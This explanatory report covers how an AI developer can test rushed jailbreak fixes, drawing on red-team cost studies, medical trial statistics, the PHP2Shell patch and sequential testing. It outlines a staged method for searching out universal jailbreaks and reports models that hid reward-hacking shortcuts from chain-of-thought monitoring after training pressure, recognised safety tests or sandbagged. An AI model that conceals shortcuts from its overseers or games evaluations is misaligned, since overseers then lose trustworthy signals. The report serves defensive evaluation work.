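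The company would therefore learn more from testing ten versions of each of 100 different attacks than from testing 100 versions of each of ten attacks. It should also keep some kinds of attack out of the classifier's training and use them only for testing. The correction makes the figure less misleading, but the figure still can't be used to predict how the classifier will perform against attacks that nobody has thought of, because nobody can calculate ρ for them.

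Attackers can also make the block rate measured in testing misleading, because they choose their prompts. A drug trial can treat its patients as a sample of future patients, since publishing the results does not change the infection. An attacker, however, sees which prompts fail, changes them and concentrates on whatever comes closest to working. Once one person succeeds, others can copy the prompt, and the block rate for that prompt may be close to zero however well the classifier did in testing. Peng and colleagues note that people have publicly broken many proposed defences within hours of release.

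A high block rate also gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. If a fix blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The company can lower that chance by suspending accounts after repeated blocks, but a simple block rate doesn't include the effect of suspensions.

When a fix has to ship the same day, an afternoon of attacks by someone who did not build it may be more useful than another 10,000 generated prompts, because that person can adapt as real attackers do. The result will be less tidy than a percentage, but "two experienced people spent four hours and found nothing" is useful evidence if the company records who they were and what they tried.

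### The cost of finding a jailbreak

A company may learn more from how much work an attacker needs to succeed than from a block rate. If each attempt costs ten cents, raising the block rate from 90% to 99% raises the average cost of a success from $1 to $10, but a $10 cost would stop hardly anyone who wanted to make a weapon.

Timm and colleagues, most of them at FAR.AI, estimated this cost for four leading models in July 2026. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biology or cyberattacks. They broke known jailbreaks into 67 components, then tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker put together.

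They screened the combinations in stages. They first tried each one on eight harmful requests per area, and only those that succeeded on at least half went on to a second set of 24. They then tried the remaining combinations on all 72 requests for that area. A jailbreak that works on 75% of requests would fail the first screen only about 3% of the time, so starting with eight requests rules out few effective attacks. A developer short of time could use the same approach to find the attacks that still get past its fix.

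| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The estimates correct for successful combinations that largely repeat one another. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit, because the researchers found no successful combination to price. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

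That caution is justified, because even if none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that works could still be as high as about 0.3%. The components allow more than 100 million combinations, so up to 300,000 of them might work. The search also left out adaptive methods, which use a model's responses to improve an attack and tend to do best against strong safeguards. In the first round of testing, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the older GPT-5.5, although the UK AI Security Institute had found one within six hours in April. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak in between, but the institute's testers could also adjust their attacks as they went.

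The dollar figures assume that an attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and the researchers did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. They could be wrong, because some jailbreaks make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that two elaborate attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of capability disappears as models improve, so a developer should not rely on it for protection.

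The comparison is more convincing as a ranking than as a list of prices. Anthropic may have had some advantage, since FAR.AI had attacked earlier versions of its classifiers, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference between dozens of jailbreaks and none. Anyone could test a fix by running the same search before and after it. FAR.AI did something similar with two versions of Grok. The expert combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four areas, which a test confined to biology would have missed.

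Some testers measure time instead of money. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every leading model it tested, but that the time needed for some had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Hours of expert work are easier to interpret than a block rate, and they help a developer judge whether a fix will last until a better one is ready. But showing that a fix withstands seven hours of attack takes at least seven hours. The invented company could show little by Tuesday evening except that breaking its fix took longer than ten minutes.

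### Harmless use

A classifier that blocks everything stops every attack, so a block rate is of little use without the false positive rate. Measuring the false positive rate takes far more tests than measuring the block rate, because false positives are rare in ordinary use and the company is looking for a small change in how often they occur.

Suppose the old classifier blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and the new one blocks 0.6%. If each of the invented company's thirty million users sent five harmless requests a day, the change would block another 150,000 requests daily. The number of requests needed in each group to detect such a rise is approximately

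n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

In this formula, p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, allowing for a change in either direction, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The company would need about 86,000 requests for each classifier. To detect a doubling from 0.5% to 1%, it would need only about 4,700 each.

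The test needs fewer requests if both classifiers run on the same saved requests, because only the requests on which they disagree reveal a difference. In the best case, the new classifier blocks everything the old one did plus one more request in every thousand. About 8,000 requests would then usually be enough. Only about eight of them would be newly blocked, and someone could read those in a few minutes to see whether they were really harmless.

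Published refusal rates for Anthropic's classifiers show how much the measured rate depends on the sample. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. That is a net difference of about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly have been from about 0.25 to 0.6 points. For the production system, Cunningham and colleagues used a shadow deployment, in which a classifier marks the requests it would have refused but does not block them. The classifier marked 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025.

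The earlier study's 0.38% and the later study's 0.05% are not directly comparable, because the first counted conversations and the second counted queries. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so most of the apparent sevenfold improvement may have come from other changes or from how they measured it. The 0.05% also includes any real attacks that the classifier caught, so the share of harmless requests blocked was probably below 0.05%.

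A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate for a few people. In the same study, the researchers set a probe and a separate classifier to each refuse 0.1% of prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did. Peng and colleagues also measured refusals on WildChat, but they had trained some of their defences on harmless prompts from it. They acknowledge that this probably explains part of their best defence's good result.

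The company therefore needs a second test of harmless requests that resemble the attack, like those in *PatchBench*. This test can be much smaller because refusals tend to rise more on these requests. To detect a rise from 5% to 20%, the company would need only about 75 requests for each classifier. An engineer and a chemist could write those in an afternoon, while the software replays thousands of ordinary requests.

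### New harm

No sample size can establish that a fix causes no new harm, because a test can detect only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to measure. OpenAI's tests of the GPT-4o update missed sycophancy for this reason. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points to a similar gap with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its step-by-step reasoning, but nobody noticed at launch because the relevant benchmark did not yet exist.

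A developer can match the search for harms to the fix. A new classifier either blocks a request or lets it through, so it will mostly cause harm by keeping people from getting help. Further training calls for broader comparisons of the old and new versions of the model, like those Pope and colleagues made. Developers have fewer kinds of harm to look for with a classifier, which is another reason to prefer one when time is short.

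The developer must also be sure that its measurement still tracks the behaviour it cares about after the fix. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google where it did not. In one training run, the company had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning a good score without doing the task as intended. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

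A developer that judged the penalty by searching the model's reasoning for talk of shortcuts would have concluded that the penalty had more than halved the problem. But signs of shortcuts in the model's finished work rose by 26% over the same run, according to a passage Cheng quotes from Google's safety report. The search was a reasonable surrogate measure before the training, when the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts. The penalty taught the model to avoid the words, which made the search less useful without improving the model's behavior.

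Google also did a comparison run in which it no longer exposed the model's reasoning to the penalty, and that model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The penalty therefore probably caused the other model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and did not produce a public model, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other systems.

The same accident has happened elsewhere, and its effects there are less certain. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI found it had scored some of its models' reasoning during training, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. The review adds that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of three models to scoring in 8% of their training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating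 inadequate processes* warns that such accidents can make a model's deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional, and that later models may learn the same habit if developers train them on the misleading reasoning.

Medicine has had similar trouble with surrogate measures, and part of the remedy is to check the result with a measure the fix did not target. If Google wanted to reduce shortcuts, it could inspect the finished code instead of the reasoning. If the invented company trained its model to refuse the factory form, it could ask a chemist whether the answers still contained a workable method, instead of counting how many opened with an apology.

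Even a measurement of the right behaviour can mislead if the model recognises the test, as GPT-6.2 Astra may have done. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers this problem together with deliberate underperformance, in which a model hides what it can do. Further training intended as a fix may teach the model to refuse when a prompt looks like a safety test, without changing its behaviour elsewhere. A large sample would not help, because all 299 prompts could be recognisable as tests in the same way.

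The problem is smaller for a separate classifier, which only labels text and has no task of its own. But it can still do better on tests than in use if the test prompts look artificial. Harmful prompts in test sets tend to be short and blunt, while the person with the factory form may paste in six pages of genuine paperwork first. The invented company could take real conversations from its logs, remove users' details, insert the reported request where someone might plausibly make it, and compare the block rate with the rate on its ordinary test prompts. If the fix does much worse in the real conversations, the company should trust that result over the one from its ordinary tests.

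## When does waiting cost more than another test is worth?

Before running another test, a company has to compare the harm the delay allows with the harm the test might prevent. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to do this with three estimates.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the fix works. B is the harm that a working fix averts before a full solution replaces it, and C is the extra harm that a bad fix does before the company withdraws it. Compared with doing nothing, releasing the fix is worth on average

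pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when p is greater than C ÷ (B + C).

C covers only the harm that the fix adds. This includes blocked harmless requests and harm from false confidence, for example if the company restores a risky feature because it thinks the jailbreak is closed. C excludes misuse of a jailbreak that a bad fix leaves open, because people could have used that jailbreak without the fix.

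Suppose a good fix prevents 100 units of harm a day and the full solution is five days away, so B is 500. A bad fix causes 50 units of harm a day. If the company catches it in two days, C is 100 and the fix needs only a 17% chance of working to be worth releasing. If the company takes 30 days to catch it, C is 1,500 and the fix needs a 75% chance. Only the detection time differs between the two cases, so a company that watches its releases closely can reasonably ship on much weaker evidence.

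Severity matters as much. If the jailbreak did ten times the damage, B would be 5,000, and even the company that needs 30 days to notice a bad fix could release at 23%. Severity scales can rank jailbreaks, but someone has to measure the harm of a jailbreak and the harm of a fix in the same units. For the factory form, that means deciding how many unanswered questions about cleaning products are as bad as one working recipe for toxic gas. People will disagree about this, but a company implicitly makes the same comparison whenever it decides to release or wait.

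It is often better to compare a rushed fix with a quick restriction than with doing nothing. Suppose the invented company switches off form-filling until the full solution arrives, which stops 90 of the 100 daily units. A new classifier can then avert only the other 10, so B falls to 50, and the threshold for the company that catches a bad fix in two days rises from 17% to 67%. A quick restriction therefore gives the company a reason to test the next fix more thoroughly.

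Most fixes also have mixed results. A fix that stops 70% of the harm prevents 350 units over the five days. If it also does 20 units of harm a day by blocking harmless requests, its net benefit is 250 units. A company can list several such outcomes, give each a probability and average them in the same way.

### What a test is worth

If a test is available, the company can also wait for the result and release the fix only if it passes. Suppose p is 0.6 and a perfect test takes one day. A good fix then has four days left to avert harm, so testing first is worth 0.6 × 400, or 240. This value doesn't depend on how long the company would take to catch a bad fix.

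| | Bad fix caught in 2 days | Bad fix caught in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of working needed to beat doing nothing | 17% | 75% |
| Value of releasing at once | 260 | −300 |
| Value of testing for a day, then releasing if the fix passes | 240 | 240 |
| Value of releasing at once and testing on the same day | 280 | 280 |

The day of testing adds 60 units of harm on average, because there is a 60% chance that the fix would have averted 100 units that day. But testing also lets the company avoid the 40% chance of releasing a bad fix. This prevents an average of 40 units of harm if the company would have caught the problem in two days, and 600 if it would have taken 30.

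In general, a perfect test is worth waiting for when p is below C ÷ (C + D), where D is the harm that a good fix would avert during the test. In the example, that threshold is 50% with quick detection and 94% with slow detection. The invented company's usual tests take nine days, so waiting for them would be pointless however accurate they were, because the full solution would arrive before they finished.

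The last row of the table has the highest values because the company gets all five days of benefit from a good fix and loses 50 on a bad one, which it withdraws after one day. This approach suits a fix that the company can reverse quickly, unless the fix could do serious damage within hours.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose 90% of good fixes and 20% of bad ones pass the one-day test. Testing first is now worth 208 with quick detection and 96 with slow detection. The company that would need 30 days to notice a bad fix should still test first, since releasing at once would lead to a loss of 300.

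If half of bad fixes passed, that company would lose 84 units on average by releasing whatever passed. A pass would raise its confidence only from 60% to 73%. By then the fix would have four useful days left instead of five, so the company would need 79% confidence to justify releasing it. The company should therefore hold the fix back even after a pass, so the test is useless for this decision.

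A test is also useless if the company would release the fix even after a failed result. Suppose the company would catch a bad fix in two days, and its test passes 80% of good fixes and 20% of bad ones. After a failed test, the fix still has a 27% chance of working, and the company needs only a 20% chance to release it. The test therefore delays the release by a day without changing the decision. Before starting a test, a company should ask which result would change its mind, and it shouldn't wait for the test if none would.

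### How medical researchers set error rates by the stakes

Drug regulators face a similar choice. Approving an ineffective drug exposes patients to its side effects, and rejecting an effective one leaves them untreated. Researchers design a conventional trial so that at most 2.5% of ineffective drugs would pass, and they recruit enough patients to give an effective drug about an 80% chance of passing. The same standards usually apply whether the disease is mild or fatal.

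In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the false approval rate that would minimise expected harm if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set a separate limit for each disease when approving medicines. For pancreatic cancer, the rate was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual limit. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, below the usual limit. An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) gave 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

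The calculation starts with a simple trial in which n patients take the new drug and n take a placebo or the existing treatment. The researchers convert the difference between the groups into a score:

Z = (difference in average response) × √(n ÷ 2σ²)

Here σ measures how much individual responses vary. The drug passes if Z is above a cutoff, which the 2.5% limit sets in a conventional design. Montazerhodjat and Lo instead chose the cutoff and the number of patients together, to minimise expected harm to everyone affected. That includes patients given an ineffective treatment during the trial and those harmed by a wrong decision afterwards. They estimated the harms from US data on the burden of each disease, and assumed that any ineffective drug also had side effects.

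The share of approved drugs that don't work depends on both the false approval rate and how many candidates work to begin with. If only one in five candidates worked, and the trial approved 80% of those, a 25% false approval rate would mean that 56% of approved drugs were ineffective, compared with 11% at the usual 2.5%. The best false approval rate would then be lower than if most candidates worked. Similarly, an AI developer whose quick fixes usually fail needs a stricter test than one whose quick fixes usually work.

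Montazerhodjat and Lo also argue that a trial should be larger when more patients will depend on its result. By that reasoning, a company with thirty million users should run more tests than one with three thousand. The larger company has less excuse for skipping them than a drug maker would, because it can run thousands of automated tests at once without adding days to the wait, though tests that depend on skilled people are harder to speed up.

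Lo and other colleagues later extended the approach to epidemics, where people infect one another while the trial runs. When an epidemic is more infectious and deadly, researchers should run a smaller trial and accept a higher false approval rate. A jailbreak that people are copying from a public forum is more like an epidemic than cancer, because each day of delay can increase the harm done on later days.

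Regulators have been slow to adopt stakes-based error rates. The FDA's special programmes for serious diseases offered faster reviews or accepted surrogate measures, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found no sign in the published descriptions that the programmes relaxed the statistical threshold. The first criterion proposed in the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier information, was still tied to the false approval rate, according to *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026). One practical reason for keeping a fixed limit is that it is easy to check. If the limit varied with the stakes, every applicant would have a reason to argue that its own case is urgent.

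### When the numbers are guesses

An AI developer has the same opportunity, because it estimates B, C and p itself and may have a commercial reason to want a particular answer. It can exaggerate p if it wants good headlines, or C if it fears complaints from customers.

The bias can also favour delay. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a partisan opinion piece from a free-market think tank, argues that the FDA is too slow because newspapers write about people harmed by a bad drug, while those who die waiting for a good one go unnoticed. An AI company has a similar incentive to wait, so replacing its estimates with a rule of always testing for longer would not remove the bias.

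One safeguard is to use ranges for B and C instead of single figures. Suppose the company and its critics agree only that B lies between 200 and 800 and C between 50 and 400. The threshold could then be anywhere from 6% to 67%. If even the critics think the fix has a 70% chance of working, it is better than doing nothing for any values in those ranges, and they can stop arguing about B and C. If the critics put the chance at 40%, the company has to narrow the ranges or find a better option.

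The company can also calculate a break-even value, the point at which the decision changes. With p at 0.6, releasing at once beats doing nothing if the company would catch a bad fix within 15 days, and beats waiting for the perfect one-day test if it would catch one within three days. For a critic who puts p at 0.4, the three-day limit falls to about 32 hours. The argument is then about how quickly the company notices bad fixes, and its past incidents provide evidence of that.

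Outsiders can also do this calculation in reverse. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest working out which harms would make a regulator's existing threshold the best one. Suppose a company says a fix is 90% likely to work but holds it back for nine days of testing. The delay makes sense only if a bad fix would do more than nine times the harm that a good one would avert in those nine days, and the company should be able to say what that harm is.

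If nobody trusts the estimate of p, the company can use minimax regret, which doesn't need it. Regret is how much worse a decision turned out than the best available choice would have, and the rule is to choose the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. With quick detection, releasing a bad fix would cause a regret of 100 and withholding a good one a regret of 500, so the company should release. With slow detection, the regrets are 1,500 and 500, so it should wait.

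The economist Charles Manski has used this reasoning to argue for partial drug approval, in which a regulator allows limited sales while trials continue, then raises or lowers the limit as evidence arrives. In the example, the minimax-regret choice is to give the fix to a share B ÷ (B + C) of users, which is 83% with quick detection and 25% with slow detection. This reduces the worst regret from 100 to about 83 in the first case and from 500 to 375 in the second.

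These figures assume that protecting a quarter of users prevents a quarter of the harm. That is reasonable for a fault like sycophancy, which affects each user separately, but much less so for the factory form, because someone whose account has the new classifier can open another and try again.

Minimax regret also ignores evidence about how likely the fix is to work. If detection is slow and everyone agrees the fix is 95% likely to work, releasing it would be worth 400 units on average, but an all-or-nothing minimax rule would still hold it back. Anyone who can exaggerate the worst case can also change the rule's answer. The rule is most useful when people roughly agree about B and C but have little idea whether the fix works.

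### The race to patch PHP

The harm from delay is often the hardest of these quantities to estimate, and some of the best evidence on it comes from software security. The programming language PHP runs more than 70% of websites, by some estimates. In October 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in.

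The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer saw signs of one of the flaws in 2024, two years before the release. The developer noticed that running out of memory at the wrong moment could make PHP corrupt its own memory. The security team considered several fixes, but each risked breaking existing software or creating new weaknesses. The team "feared the repercussions of shipping the wrong choice", and work stalled and restarted over months.

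Their caution made sense at first. Nobody knew of a working attack, so B seemed small, and a bad change to software on most of the world's websites could have made C enormous. But waiting is worthwhile only if it brings better evidence or a better fix, and much of this delay, which the Foundation calls "a structural failure", brought neither.

B rose sharply on August 11, 2026, when a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day. The team made the repair its top priority, but Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, writes that the fix changed 390 files and that its final version dates from October 18. Details leaked on October 20, two days before the planned release, and the team moved the release up by one day. According to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI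 review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, the team could not release the fix sooner because it was still packaging it.

Attacks began before the patches came out, though it is unclear how long before. Amazon dated the first attempts to October 17, four days before the patches, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) and *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first suspicious request reached its decoy servers about 16 hours before the patches. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) puts its first sighting about five hours before. Each company sees only the traffic that reaches its own machines, so the earliest date is the most informative, and the attacks could have started even earlier.

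Counting attempts would have greatly overstated the harm. By October 28, GreyNoise had recorded 209,276 attempts to exploit the flaws, roughly 28,000 a day, but only two successes, both that day and from the same address. A researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful attacks by October 26, on decoys set up to be easy targets. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no known public case of a successful attack on a real organisation at that point. Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and that China-linked hackers had breached a US government-linked network.

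A better estimate of the daily harm multiplies the number of exposed systems by the chance of a successful attack on each and by the damage each successful attack does. For PHP, the chance of a successful attack seems to have been low in the first week and then to have risen as attackers improved their methods. An average over the first few days would have understated the danger in the following weeks.

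Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. The small number of known successful attacks doesn't answer that question, because quick patching, or going offline as hundreds of sites did, may have stopped others. The team also had to decide on October 20, knowing that exploit details were circulating but not how long attackers would take to make them work. Emergency patches were not automatic, however. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported that a further flaw would not get one.

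AI developers would probably gain more from a quick release than PHP's developers did. Website owners had to install the PHP patch themselves, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive one. Attackers could also study the patch to learn how the flaw worked. A company that updates a classifier on its own servers protects every user of that service at once, and attackers cannot download the new version to examine it.

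### Shorter deadlines for disclosure

While a jailbreak or software flaw is secret, the harm from delay depends mostly on how soon someone else will find it. This is the reasoning in Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). When the company finds a flaw in other people's software, it tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it before disclosing the flaw publicly. For serious flaws reported by its researchers from January 1, 2027, it is cutting this time from 90 days to 30. Other flaws get 45 days, and the limit for flaws attackers are already exploiting stays at seven days.

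Anthropic argues that the old deadline assumed a flaw would probably stay private for months, but that when one AI model can find a flaw, another is now increasingly likely to find it too. The company says it is seeing more such rediscoveries but gives no rate. The PHP case is consistent with its argument, since Calif and OpenAI reported the same underlying flaw on the same day.

A simple model shows how much rediscovery can matter. Suppose attackers have a fixed chance each day of obtaining a secret flaw, and keep it once they have it. The table gives the average number of days they would have the flaw before the deadline if nobody fixed it before then.

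| Attackers' daily chance of obtaining the flaw | 90-day deadline | 30-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.0 days | 0.5 days |
| 1% | 31 days | 4.2 days |

Cutting the deadline by two-thirds reduces the average exposure by more than two-thirds, because a longer wait gives attackers both more chances to find the flaw and more time to use it. If AI has raised the daily chance that attackers find the flaw from 0.1% to 1%, a 30-day deadline leaves about the same exposure as a 90-day deadline did before. These percentages are illustrative, but a developer could replace them with estimates from its own records of how often unconnected researchers report the same flaw and how far apart the reports arrive.

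The benefit depends on maintainers working faster. If a flaw is still open on day 30, publishing it reveals it to every attacker at once. PHP's developers needed 71 days from Calif's report to the release, so a repair of that size would miss the new deadline. Anthropic will agree to other timelines for software that is hard to update and for flaws that require changes to a technical standard, and it will send a patch with its report where it can. But some maintainers were missing even the old deadline. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic already holds unpublished serious reports that are more than 90 days old. Anthropic is giving those maintainers another 30 days.

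The same model applies to a jailbreak that only one trustworthy researcher knows about. On Tuesday morning, before anyone had posted the factory form, the invented company might have estimated a 1% chance per day that someone else would find it. Nine days of testing would then have added less than half a day of exposure on average. Once the form was on a public forum at noon, the same tests would have added nine days of exposure.

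## How can a fix be tested while it is being released?

Besides testing for nine days or not at all, the company with the factory form can end a test as soon as the results are clear enough, or give the fix to some users while it tests further. Both options mean acting on results as they arrive, which the calculations for a fixed number of tries don't account for.

### Stopping at the first good result

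Suppose a fix blocks only 98% of attempts, and the company wants 299 blocks in a row as evidence that the rate is above 99%. The fix has about a 0.2% chance of passing. But if the engineer restarts the count after every miss and continues for up to 3,000 tries, the chance of getting a run of 299 rises to about 12%, even though the engineer hasn't falsified any results.

Medical researchers faced this problem decades ago. In 1974, the statistician Klim McPherson showed that if researchers test accumulating data ten times at the usual 5% level, an ineffective treatment has nearly a 20% chance of passing at least once. To keep the overall risk at 5%, they would have to use a threshold of 1.07% each time (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*).

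More frequent checks make the problem worse. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) simulated surveys with no effect to find. Checking after every ten respondents, up to 2,500, produced a false finding in about 35% of the surveys. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022), a paper from Netflix, compared two identical streams of data 100 times, checking after every new pair of observations. One standard test reported a difference in 64 of the 100 runs, and another did so in 57. A test designed for repeated checking did not report a difference in any run.

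Early results mislead because chance can easily make one option look better in a small sample. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of two equally good treatments. About 40% of the way through, 45 patients had done well on one treatment and 29 on the other, which would have counted as statistically significant. At the end the gap was still 16 patients, but it was no longer significant in the larger sample.

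### Wald's test

In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, the mathematician Abraham Wald (1945) set out a test that allows a decision after every observation. Manufacturers used it during the Second World War to check the quality of their products. After each result, they accepted the batch, rejected it or took another sample.

To use it on a fix, the company chooses a block rate that would be good enough, g₁, and one that would not, g₀. After b blocks and m misses, it calculates how much more probable those results are at the good rate than at the bad one:

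Λ = (g₁ ÷ g₀)ᵇ × ((1 − g₁) ÷ (1 − g₀))ᵐ

The company also chooses α, the highest chance it will accept that a bad fix is released, and β, the highest chance it will accept that a good fix is rejected. It releases the fix when Λ reaches (1 − β) ÷ α, rejects it when Λ falls to β ÷ (1 − α), and otherwise keeps testing.

Suppose the invented company decides that a 99% block rate is good enough and 95% is not, and sets α at 1% and β at 10%. Λ starts at 1, and the company releases the fix if Λ reaches 90 or rejects it if Λ falls to about 0.1. Each block multiplies Λ by 1.042 and each miss divides it by five, so one miss cancels about 39 blocks.

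| Misses so far | Total blocks needed for release | Reject if the latest miss comes after no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | – |
| 1 | 149 | One miss cannot reject the fix |
| 2 | 188 | 22 blocks |
| 3 | 227 | 61 blocks |

A fix can be released if it blocks the first 110 attempts. If it misses one early on, it must block 39 more before release, and if it misses two of the first 24, it is rejected.

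If the engineer had promised to reject the fix at the first miss, 90 straight blocks would have given the same protection against accepting a fix that blocks only 95% of attempts. But a fix that blocks 99% of attempts would fail that test about 60% of the time. The engineer's test requires 20 more blocks because it can continue after a miss.

Wald's test needs about 165 tries on average when the true block rate is 99%, and about 70 when it is 95%. A test with a fixed number of tries would need 229 to meet the same limits on error, and could allow up to four misses. Wald's test saves the most tries on bad fixes, which is useful to an engineer who has to test three candidates in one afternoon.

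Passing this test is weaker evidence than 299 straight blocks. It makes a block rate as low as 95% unlikely, but it does not show that the rate is above 99%. A fix that blocks 97.5% of attempts would pass about 38% of the time, after an average of about 200 tries. A company that does not want to release such a fix would need a g₀ closer to 99% and a longer test.

Clinical researchers have seldom used Wald's method. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that this may be because a trial could continue indefinitely if the true effect lay between the two chosen values. This objection is serious when each observation takes a patient and three months, but much less so when each takes seconds. The company can also set a limit of perhaps 500 tries and treat a fix that is still undecided by then as a failure.

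Grading errors are a bigger threat. With a grader like FAR.AI's, even a perfect fix would fail the hypothetical company's test more than half the time, so someone should reread each apparent miss before counting it. The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent, so if the company tests variants of the form, it should draw them at random from many kinds of attack instead of working through one kind at a time.

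### Group sequential designs

Researchers running medical trials usually review the results at a few scheduled points instead of after every patient. In a group sequential design, they fix the number of reviews in advance and set a stricter threshold for each one, so that the overall risk of a false success stays at about 5%. The thresholds below are p-values for five evenly spaced reviews. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment has no effect.

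| Review | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 | 0.05 |

Pocock's design makes it easiest to stop at the first review but has the strictest final threshold. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 design allows stopping early only if the result is overwhelming, and it keeps the final threshold close to the usual 0.05.

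These designs assume that the reviews happen on schedule. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets published a more flexible method, called alpha spending. Researchers decide in advance how much of the 5% risk they can use by the time any given share of the data has arrived. If a review planned for the halfway point happens at 53%, they recalculate its threshold.

Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots from stroke patients. The investigators planned to recruit 690 patients and review the results at 25%, 50% and 75%. At the first review, after 174 patients, the p-value was 0.004, below the threshold of 0.0125, so they stopped recruiting. The estimated benefit barely changed when they added the results of patients who had enrolled but were not included in that review.

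An AI developer could use alpha spending in a live A/B test, where requests arrive faster in the evening than at night. Early in the test, it might require strong evidence to widen the release, because good results in the first hour could be luck rather than a sign that the fix is harmless. It might pause the release on weaker evidence of harm. Stopping early because a fix looks unlikely to succeed does not raise the risk of approving a bad one, but the developer will sometimes abandon a good fix.

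### Confidence sequences

Some live tests need constant monitoring, with software ready to stop the release at any moment. These tests can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. That 95% holds however often anyone checks the results and whatever their reason for stopping. The 95% of an ordinary confidence interval applies only to a single calculation at a planned time.

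The method can use a running score called an e-process, which cannot grow on average if the fix makes no difference. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game without borrowing. The gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. A developer who acts only when the score reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often they check the score.

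The ratio in Wald's test is a score of this kind. If the invented company ignored the lower boundary and waited for Λ to reach 100 instead of 90, it would need 112 blocks in a row. Its chance of ever approving a 95% fix would then be at most 1%, even if the engineer changed their mind several times about when to stop.

This freedom makes the intervals wider. Molitor and colleagues reanalysed 27 effects from a survey of 18,021 Europeans about asylum seekers. Ordinary intervals excluded zero for 24 of the effects, and confidence sequences did so for 20. Those 20 included all the strongest effects, so the method mainly missed borderline ones.

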